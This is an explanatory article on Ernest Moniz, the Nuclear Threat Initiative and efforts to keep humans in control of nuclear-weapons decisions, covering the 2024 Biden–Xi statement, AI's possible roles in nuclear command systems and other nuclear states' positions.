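# Ernest Moniz on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons use: the US–China statement and its extension to other states

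## Ernest Moniz, NTI and how a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use one. Advances in artificial intelligence have made it a subject of diplomacy. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants the other nuclear-armed states to do the same. Ernest Moniz, who led NTI from 2017 to 2025, has done much of its public advocacy on the issue.

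Moniz took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford in 1972, joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a year later and headed its physics department from 1991 to 1995, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ernest J. Moniz*. From 2013 to January 2017 he was Barack Obama's Secretary of Energy. The Department of Energy designs and maintains American nuclear warheads, and three of its 17 national laboratories are weapons laboratories. Moniz also negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran alongside the Secretary of State.

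In June 2017 Moniz succeeded Sam Nunn, a former Democratic senator from Georgia, as NTI's chief executive. Nunn had founded NTI in 2001 with the media entrepreneur Ted Turner, and Moniz joined them as co-chair. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, took over as chief executive on 17 November 2025, while Moniz stayed on as co-chair of the board, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Board Elects Christine E. Wormuth as President and CEO* (2025). The board has since elected the businessman Ray Rothrock to succeed Nunn as chair. NTI's publications since Wormuth's arrival are therefore Moniz's own statements only if he signed them. Moniz also founded and runs the EFI Foundation, an energy research group, which gives him a second platform.

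Biden and Xi issued a leader-level statement, a public promise or principle that heads of state affirm without a treaty, legal force or verification. Moniz also knows detailed, verified agreements well. The Iran deal ran to 159 pages, and in a January 2018 speech published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he said it rested on verification, not trust. But he has defended simple statements too. In Des Moines in December 2019, he recalled Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint declaration that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody should fight one. He acknowledged that people might object that this was "only a statement", but he thought it was very consequential and suggested that repeating it might be a way to bring in China. The remarks are in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ernest J. Moniz at the Greater Des Moines Committee on Foreign Relations* (2019).

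Efforts to extend a statement of this kind usually start with the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises these five as nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea have built them outside the treaty's terms, and almost all outside analysts believe Israel has them too. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks include no officials. As a private body, NTI can take part only in the last two.

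### From a warning to an order

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes a decision to use nuclear weapons as the end of a long process that runs through many connected systems (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Together these are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

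In some crises a leader would have days to think, but planners worry most about the case where missiles are already in the air and the leader must choose whether to fire before they land. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), an NTI paper, puts the decision time, the time between a warning and the last moment to order a response, at about 15 minutes for an attack by intercontinental missiles.

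The process starts with American and Russian satellites, which look for the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars, which then detect the missile in flight. Because the two methods rely on different physics, a fault in one should not produce a convincing alarm in both. AI could combine their data with other intelligence, compare a heat signature with those of known launches, or predict the path of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre and which ground radars detect late. Training data is scarce because there have been few real launches of the newer missiles and few failures of early warning, so engineers would have to train such a system partly on simulations.

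The next step is assessment. In the United States, analysts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado check whether the launch is real, whether radar data match the satellite data and where the missile is heading. If they judge the alert to be an error, they don't pass it on. In Russia, an automated warning goes to the leadership while a duty officer reports by a separate channel and can argue for blocking it. AI could speed up assessment. Hruby and Miller describe a system that alerts leaders as soon as a satellite detects a launch from a site where preparations were already visible. Leaders would gain minutes, but the first alert would reach them before radar had confirmed the launch.

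Military and political officials then confer to advise the leader, and staff prepare possible responses. Software could assemble a picture of the crisis, estimate the damage from each option, or simulate the next several moves by playing both sides. Hruby and Miller see real value in this because a good system might establish that no massive attack was under way even as panic spread on social media. They also worry that a wrong analysis could pass from a conventional battlefield system into the nuclear one, since the Pentagon plans to connect the two. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they hear. He wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

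It is hard to tell how much of this is already happening. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. This is slightly at odds with testimony he quotes from March 2025, in which General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command promised to use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

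The fourth step is the decision itself, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Des Moines transcript, Moniz traced this arrangement to Cold War fears of a nuclear Pearl Harbor. The reasoning was that if the country must be ready to launch within two minutes, there is no time to consult anyone else. AI could enter at this step only by replacing the person who decides. The nearest thing to a precedent is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership had failed, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. According to Russian authors, this design still left the final action to people.

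Some strategists would go further. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American military educators whom Hruby and Miller discuss, proposed an AI system with responses chosen in advance, because faster weapons were leaving a president too little time. On their view, a certain and automatic reply also deters an attacker. Hruby and Miller answer that it is hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter. This doesn't quite address the argument, which is itself about deterrence. A proposal by the retired admiral James Winnefeld addresses it better. While the missiles were still in flight, the president would say what should happen if they proved real and killed him or her. Commanders would act only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting some hours. Retaliation would remain likely without a machine having to order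 it.

Finally, the order has to reach the forces. AI could reroute messages around damaged links or spot an intruder in the network. Hruby and Miller rank these as the most beneficial and least risky of the NC3 uses they examine, and automated retaliation as the most dangerous.

A promise that a human will make "the decision" covers only the fourth of these five steps. A president could receive a warning that AI had assembled and options that AI had ranked, approve one of them within ten minutes, and still keep the promise. Hruby and Miller doubt that a person in that position could catch a machine's mistake, because they would not have time to work out an independent answer. People under pressure also tend to accept a machine's output even when it contradicts their own expert judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similar point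 at an NTI event that Moniz hosted. According to NTI's Patricia Jaworek, he said, "Compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk."

The US government has a broader phrase, "human in the loop", which requires a person at the steps that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Engineers use a narrower definition, in which a human *in* the loop makes the final decision, a human *on* the loop supervises a system that runs by itself, and a human *out of* the loop does neither. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that missile detection should have people on the loop instead of in it, to gain speed. Air Force and Space Force officials have also spoken of keeping humans in "or at least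 on" the loop, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*.

### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks before. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow. His instructions were to pass the warning to his superiors, but he told them instead that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not yet trust the satellites. Ground radar detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flare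 of rocket engines.

Petrov doubted the machine itself, for reasons its designers had not built into it. Software can apply a rule about small attacks only if its designers think of the rule first. A system that has learned from data can fail badly in a situation unlike any in its training, which Hruby and Miller call brittleness. The episode is less reassuring as evidence for human control in general. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false, and an officer with more faith in the new satellites might have reported an attack. The episode also took place at the assessment step. If Petrov had passed the alarm on, the decision would still have been fully under human control, but the Soviet leader would have had a false warning to base it on.

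Petrov's false alarm went no further than the warning staff, but Moniz said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2024) that the presidents of the United States and Russia had on several occasions received incorrect information about incoming strikes. He was arguing for fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, and he wanted these reviews to cover AI.

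### Where NTI's position began

Moniz's interest in AI grew out of this older worry about mistakes. In the January 2018 speech he called miscalculation, accident and terrorism the likeliest causes of nuclear use, and he listed ways computers could bring it about: a cyberattack that disrupts early warning, malicious code that enters through a supplier, or a response aimed at the wrong party. In Des Moines in December 2019 he added AI, which he said "may look like a very attractive way of doing decision-making" when time is very short. This was a single, undeveloped remark in a long speech. But in the same speech he recommended working to give presidents longer to decide, which would weaken the case for automation whether or not anyone promised to avoid it.

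NTI treated the subject more fully in August 2021, in a paper by Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller. Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three weapons laboratories, and left NTI that July to oversee nuclear security at the Department of Energy. Miller had been an NTI intern and was by then a doctoral student at MIT. They thanked Moniz for encouraging them to weigh the benefits and perils of technology. The paper carries the usual notice that its views are not necessarily those of NTI's board, so it is better read as the starting point of NTI's position than as a formal statement of it.

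Hruby and Miller expected nuclear states to adopt AI whatever anyone advised, and they thought several uses would make war less likely. Better warning could give leaders more time, and secure communications could reassure a state that it need not fire early. If AI helped satellites find mobile missile launchers, the state doing the watching would get warning of an attack. But they thought a country with a small arsenal, such as China or North Korea, might fear losing its missiles before it could use them, and respond by building more or by planning to launch sooner.

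Hruby and Miller recommended open research on making AI safe in high-consequence systems, international talks about its effects on stability, and public declarations by nuclear states on the role of human operators or the limits of AI. They gave three examples of what a state might declare. The first was that humans will always authorise nuclear use. The second ruled out fully autonomous nuclear weapons, meaning weapons that find and choose their own targets. Elsewhere in the paper they proposed a ban on these until the technology is better understood. The third, which was more unusual, was that any AI that advises on a nuclear response should always offer non-nuclear options too. Unlike a promise about the decision alone, this would affect the advice a leader receives.

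Hardly any of the declarations Hruby and Miller wanted existed in 2021. They found no public American statement on automated control of nuclear weapons, although analysts agreed that the United States would keep a human in charge. For Russia, they relied on a researcher, Petr Topychkanov, who said that automation had never replaced humans there. China had published no policy on human supervision of AI in its nuclear systems, and Hruby and Miller called this lack of clarity concerning.

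## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 and the response to it

In 2022 the United States became the first of the P5 to make a declaration of the kind Hruby and Miller wanted. In its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who suggested the idea while working at the White House in 2021, recalled in ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials found it odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks it slipped into the review because they had more pressing concerns. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment the same year.

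### From Woodside to Lima

American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council who appeared on the same podcast. An early opportunity came when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense, for *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), that AI in nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and Chinese officials had shown some interest. But neither Biden's remarks after the meeting nor the White House's official summary mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with AI.

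The presidents agreed at Woodside to work together on AI risk, and diplomats and experts from both countries met in Geneva in 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that the meeting had no significant results, although the two sides identified some risks that needed more work.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, France and Britain had committed to human control of nuclear weapons. Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", he said, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. He added that such a norm would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

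Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan, China analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought that China already agreed with the United States on the principle. Chan cited a UN speech that March in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. Zhang was speaking of weapons in general and did not mention the decision to use nuclear ones. GZERO Media reported in *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* that Chan also expected Chinese leaders to hesitate over anything more explicit while they had other disputes with Washington.

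At a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", which included a pledge to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. China did not adopt the blueprint. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House had already disclosed that China was refusing to commit to human control.

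Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A reporter asked Sullivan how China came to change its position since Seoul. He said that was a question for the Chinese, and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The exchange is in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

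In his later essay, Sullivan said the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. If China accepted the language in talks with the United States, it would openly disagree with Russia, its partner, on a nuclear question.

China may not have had to change its position much, though. The Seoul blueprint dealt with military AI as a whole, and its nuclear pledge covered "all actions" concerning nuclear use, whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi called it "a much simpler, less expansive statement" than the American policy of 2022. The United States kept that broader policy. On 24 October, three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security that restated that a human should stay in the loop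 for informing and executing nuclear decisions, as Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

### What the sentence covers

The sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, so its purpose is clear enough, but it does not mention AI, and taken literally it would apply equally to a simple automatic trigger from the 1980s. The word "maintain" implies that humans are already in control in both countries, so neither has to change anything. The presidents affirmed a "need", which is a shared opinion about what ought to happen, but neither committed to doing anything by a particular date or in a particular way.

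"Human" in the Lima wording could mean anyone, so a duty officer with authority to launch would satisfy the principle as well as a head of state would. The American policy of 2022 is more specific, since it refers to decisions by the president.

It is also unclear how many decisions "the decision" covers. McGuire argues that a human must make the first choice to use a nuclear weapon, but he expects leaders to delegate many choices once a nuclear war has begun. He thinks AI might make some of them. The Lima sentence fits both his view and the stricter view that a person must approve every use. The 2022 policy also covered the decision to end nuclear use, which the Lima sentence does not mention.

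The sentence also does not cover early warning or decision support, the software that analyses a crisis and ranks a leader's options. Some of the Americans behind the policy would not have wanted it to exclude AI from those uses. McGuire called it "profoundly wrong" to read the principle as a ban on AI in NC3, because he expects AI to be very useful for detecting attacks. But the sentence does not rule out bad warning systems either.

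Delivery systems are another gap. Vaddi described a future war in which a president approves a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then carry out most of it, striking their targets without separate approval for each. Vaddi said the United States has no nuclear delivery systems that work this way. McGuire would favour a separate rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, at least for now.

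The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also raises the possibility that autonomous conventional weapons might attack sites connected with a country's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply. If a leader personally ordered that reply, no one would have violated the Lima principle.

The presidents did not arrange verification or further talks on the subject. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions open channels of communication in several places, but none for discussing AI and nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters that he was not "projecting that there will be further steps", and that it was up to China whether to take any.

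### Two governments, three accounts

The United States and China each published their own account of the meeting instead of signing a joint document, and both accounts include the sentence on human control. Vaddi considers this a win by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement". Sullivan did call it an agreement and said the readout would use that word too, but the published American text uses the verb "affirmed".

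In the American readout, the sentence on human control comes after one about addressing AI risks, improving AI safety and cooperating internationally, and before one in which the presidents stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes human control over nuclear use but leaves out the caution about military AI. It also leaves out the words about AI risks and safety, keeping only international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

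About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a second account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes all the material missing from the first. It lists human control and prudence in military AI among the "common understandings" of the meeting. The ministry's first English text said the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, while the second said they "affirmed" it, as in the American version. The ministry used both words within a morning, so little can be concluded from the difference. The omissions are more interesting, but the fuller text followed so quickly that they look like a choice about emphasis rather than a dispute over what the presidents had said.

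### Sullivan's explanation

Sullivan told a reporter in Lima that he didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He said a simple proposition about human control was a good place to start.

Sullivan also distinguished nuclear risk reduction from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He used "nuclear risk reduction" to mean the practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation. On this account, the statement mattered mainly because two rivals had managed to make it. He was not claiming that it would stop something either government was planning.

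### Moniz and NTI after Lima

After the Woodside summit a year earlier, Moniz said in a statement on NTI's website that the resumption of military-to-military contacts was "a very positive development". He urged the two governments to build on the talks about nuclear weapons and arms control that their diplomats had held earlier that month. The Lima meeting produced a principle but no new talks, so it fell short of what he had urged in 2023.

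His view of the Lima sentence itself is harder to establish. In February 2026 he and four others convened *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement by NTI and four other organisations, including the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank. The European Leadership Network published it. Moniz and the other signatories warned that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could raise the risk of nuclear use. They asked every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, possibly through fail-safe reviews, and asked the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting this around the NPT review conference in April 2026. They did not mention Lima, and cited as precedent the P5 declaration of January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

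Moniz may well have welcomed the Lima sentence, since he had defended leader-level statements in Des Moines and hoped that repeating one might bring in China, but the 2026 statement gives no opinion of Lima's wording. It asks governments to conduct fail-safe reviews, which would examine the systems involved in warning and threat assessment, two steps that the Lima sentence leaves out. The signatories pointed out that such safeguards need no negotiation, treaty or verification. A government could therefore start without waiting for its rivals, although nobody outside would know how well it had done the work.

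NTI's own publications follow a similar pattern. Three months after Lima, it published *Statement by the EASLG* (Abe, Acton and colleagues), from the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of former officials and experts. The group wrote that cyber threats and AI had compounded the risk of nuclear war, and called fail-safe reviews urgent. Its statement too built on the 2022 declaration and did not mention Lima. NTI does not list Moniz as an author. In a September 2026 blog post, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, NTI argued that governments were already integrating AI into nuclear systems without adequate guardrails, and called for a new generation of reviews that account for AI. This is NTI's position and not a statement by Moniz.

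Dean, who made the State Department's public request in May 2024, had become NTI's vice president for global nuclear policy by February 2026 and signed that month's statement with Moniz.

### Is the promise empty?

The Lima statement is not binding. When a reporter asked Sullivan the same day whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who was due to take office in January, would carry it out, he replied, "No, obviously not." The statement also doesn't appear to have led to detailed rules within the American government. Futurism reported that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to put AI into NC3.

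Compliance is also nearly impossible to check. Sullivan wrote that counting algorithms, or working out everything a given algorithm can do, is very different from counting missiles and warheads. Vaddi said that to turn the statement into something real, each country would have to understand how the other is integrating AI into its military, which both keep closely guarded. Satellite photographs can show a new missile silo but not who, or what, would order a launch from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats the difficulty of verification as a reason for states to manage the risk through self-imposed limits. This is a fair defence of modest declarations in general, but it gives China and the United States no particular reason to trust each other's.

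A third complaint is that the promise forbids something nobody would do. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whatever happens to technology or law. This seems especially true of authoritarian leaders, because a ruler who won't share power with generals or a parliament has little reason to hand the most important decision to software.

But distrust of subordinates can also make automation more attractive. A leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack must either accept that there might be no retaliation, delegate the decision in advance, or automate it. If he distrusts his officers, he might find automation the least bad option. Perimeter was a partly automated response to the same fear, and Lowther and McGiffin wanted a more fully automated system for the United States, which is a democracy. So the promise rules out something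 a government might one day want, though a frightened leader might not feel bound by one sentence in a readout.

The best reply to these objections is that the statement was China's first of its kind, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. China has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so McGuire was exaggerating when he said that the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy". But in 2021 Hruby and Miller found no Chinese policy on human supervision of AI in nuclear systems, and the 2024 statement gives other governments a public position to hold China to.

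Defenders can also say that the statement required little of either country. Neither gave up a weapon or a research programme, so even a small benefit would justify it. This seems at odds with Sullivan's account of more than a year of hard bargaining. Both can be true only if the content was easy to agree on and the difficulty was political, because China had to accept an American proposal that Russia disliked. In that case, the length of the negotiation is evidence that China took a diplomatic step, but not that the statement restrains anyone. Sullivan also has an obvious interest in presenting the statement as an achievement, since his own administration negotiated it.

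A promise that is easy to make may still do harm if people think it covers more than it does. Shanahan cites the Lima statement as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch, but the presidents affirmed nothing about execution. A reader who knew the statement only from this summary would think that the two governments had covered carrying out a launch as well as the decision to order it.

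The remaining reply is that Biden and Xi gave later governments a text to build on, and to some extent this has happened. A senior Trump administration official told Politico that the administration "supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons", which is nearly the Lima wording. Outside experts have used the sentence as a starting point for more detailed proposals. *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a commentary from the European Leadership Network, calls it "an encouraging precedent" that needs practical conditions, such as telling leaders when AI has produced an assessment and leaving them time to reject it. The time to add such conditions may be short. After a workshop with 30 nuclear and AI specialists, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) concluded that American NC3 was not ready for rapid adoption of AI, which left a "narrow but valuable window" to set terms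 before the pressure to deploy it grew.

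## Extending the commitment: the five-power statement of 2022 and the Shenzhen summit of 2026

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the P5 jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had first endorsed the sentence in 1985, and Biden and Vladimir Putin had repeated it in Geneva in June 2021. Although it does not concern AI, the 2022 statement is the nearest precedent for extending the Lima statement, because two rivals agreed on a principle and the other recognised nuclear powers later joined them.

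Moniz and Nunn welcomed the sentence both times. In a 2021 response published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, they called it "an important foundation for reducing nuclear risks". Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, again called it an important foundation and noted that the five had never before affirmed it together. China was now among the states affirming it, as Moniz had hoped in Des Moines two years earlier.

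In 2021 Biden and Putin also agreed to begin a dialogue on strategic stability, after extending New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Moniz and Nunn endorsed those steps. In 2022 they wrote that leaders "now must instruct their governments" to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons, expand talks on reducing risk, give the weapons a smaller role in defence policy, and cut arsenals, starting with an American–Russian successor to New START.

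Little of this happened. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven weeks after the statement, and Washington broke off the strategic stability dialogue after three meetings, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts that New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement and that France announced plans to enlarge its arsenal a month later. The United States did finish a review of its nuclear safeguards in 2024, but Congress had ordered it separately.

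The invasion of Ukraine did not break the 2022 promise, which does not cover conventional war. When Moniz told Physics Today in 2024 that Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine had "violated all kinds of norms, including Russian norms", he meant a different commitment, the P5's agreement not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Still, Putin had endorsed the 2022 promise while his army was massing on Ukraine's border, so other governments could learn very little about his plans from his endorsement. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but it is impossible to show that the promise had anything to do with that.

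Moniz continued to support the principle. In February 2023 he co-led the group behind the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"* (2023), in which former and serving leaders, including Russians, warned that governments must do more to build on the principle.

### What each state has said about human control

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects public statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

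| State | Date and occasion | What it said | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, defence AI strategy | It will maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | The weapons as a whole |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022, joint paper for the NPT review conference | They will keep human control and involvement in all critical actions | Informing and executing decisions on use |
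| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review; May 2026, report for the NPT review conference | It will keep a human in the loop in all cases | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| China | November 2024, with the United States in Lima | It affirmed the need for human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | People must take "ultimate responsibility" | "All relevant weapons systems" |
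| Russia | 2026, report for the NPT review conference | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | Decisions "will remain under human control" | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | 2024, Seoul blueprint; later, a submission to the UN | It endorsed the blueprint and "supports" the principle | Informing and executing decisions (blueprint); decisions on use (submission) |
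| Israel | No statement listed | | |
| North Korea | No statement listed | | |

Britain seems to have been the first of the P5 to adopt an official policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons use. An account on ChinaTalk treats the American Nuclear Posture Review as the first, but the Biden administration published it in October 2022, after both the British strategy and the joint paper.

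The American, British and French promise is the widest. In Lima, Sullivan could give no assurance about the next government, but the Trump administration's restatement of the American version in May 2026 eases that doubt. Congress has endorsed a narrower principle, that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision.

The passage on human control in China's white paper is more general than the Lima sentence and does not mention nuclear weapons. It closely resembles what China's ambassador told the UN in March 2024, eight months before Xi accepted the nuclear wording. The white paper neither withdraws nor builds on what Xi affirmed.

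Russia was the last of the five to address nuclear weapons directly. A policy brief from the European Leadership Network (February 2025) noted that some of the P5 had still not explicitly declared that humans should have the final say. Two months earlier, Russia had told the UN that human control over weapons with AI was an important constraint. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. Its 2026 report is more specific about nuclear weapons and refers to strict oversight by the country's top leaders. Even so, a "decisive role" for human judgement would be compatible with a lot of automation, including Perimeter.

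India's sentence covers about as much as the Lima sentence. On paper, Pakistan has gone further than China, because the Seoul blueprint also covers informing and executing decisions. But in its own submission, Pakistan urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the principle, and the NPT's definition of that term excludes Pakistan.

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it would be difficult for it to promise how it would decide to use them. A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatic" could mean that officers would follow standing orders, rather than that a machine would launch the strike, but even that is hard to reconcile with a promise that a person will decide at the time.

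Sources differ on whether these statements count as commitments. The Arms Control Association credits all five NPT nuclear powers with announcing or making a commitment, while Perry World House says that governments have found it easy to disavow letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Both are right, since seven states have made public statements but none has accepted a legal duty. The Arms Control Association also found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

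### Moniz's argument for including every nuclear state

Moniz has argued for involving every nuclear state mainly when discussing safeguards against mistakes. Moniz and Nunn (2021) called in the Washington Post for "red-line understandings with other nuclear nations" that would rule out cyberattacks on nuclear systems, and for a joint centre where governments would exchange early-warning data. They addressed their closing appeal to all nuclear-armed states.

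Moniz and Sam Nunn gave a fuller reason in Foreign Affairs in 2023. The dangers that had led Washington to review its own systems "almost certainly exist in other capitals", they wrote, so every nuclear state has a vital national interest in preventing a mistake or security breach from becoming a disaster. They added that the world could not wait for more peaceful times. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on "Confronting the New Nuclear Peril"* quotes both passages. Moniz wrote these pieces before the Lima statement, and neither is about a promise of human control, so applying their reasoning to such a promise is an inference.

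The shared danger is a good reason to extend the commitment beyond the five recognised nuclear powers (the P5). False alarms can happen in any country with early-warning systems, and a mistaken launch would have consequences beyond that country's borders. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. A P5 statement would not have covered either country.

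The wish to avoid a mistaken launch is a weaker reason for a common promise than for a national policy, because a government can keep its own leader in charge without asking others to do the same. A public promise might reassure a neighbour who would otherwise assume the worst, but the neighbour can't check it. Governments also want to be sure they could retaliate, which can conflict with caution. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that nobody can judge the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command apart from a country's forces, doctrine and priorities. A country with a few vulnerable missiles may accept a risk of error that one with submarines hidden at sea would not. These differences make it easier for governments to agree on a short principle than on a set of rules, though each is then free to interpret the principle.

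Moniz and Nunn's point about not waiting for peaceful times applies best to steps that one government can take alone. A joint statement needs governments that are willing to negotiate. In 2023 Sullivan proposed that the P5 commit to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear command and control, along with crisis channels and notice of missile launches. In 2024 Alexandra Bell, a senior arms control official, reported in the U.S. State Department's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* that the five had not reached consensus.

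The forum is weak. Officials of the five states have met occasionally since 2010, but never at the level of heads of state, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). They met again in New York in October 2026, and none of the governments has publicly said what they discussed. France, which chairs the process, had announced an agenda for the year that included strategic risks, a halt to producing material for bombs, and the nuclear test ban, but did not mention AI.

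Perry World House is more hopeful. It suggests that talks on AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than talks on other nuclear subjects, because concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum that arms control lacks. It also argues that an agreement reached now would remain relevant for years because armed forces adopt technology slowly, contrary to the usual objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. That seems right for a rule about who decides on nuclear use, because such a rule would not depend on any particular AI model.

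### The four states outside the treaty

A statement by all nine nuclear-armed states would raise a problem of recognition. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and its other members gave up nuclear weapons on that basis. If the P5 leaders issued a statement with India, Pakistan and North Korea, some of those members might conclude that the way to gain acceptance was to build a bomb and wait. The worry is most serious in the case of North Korea, which joined the treaty and then announced that it was leaving. Israel would object because taking part would amount to admitting that it has nuclear weapons.

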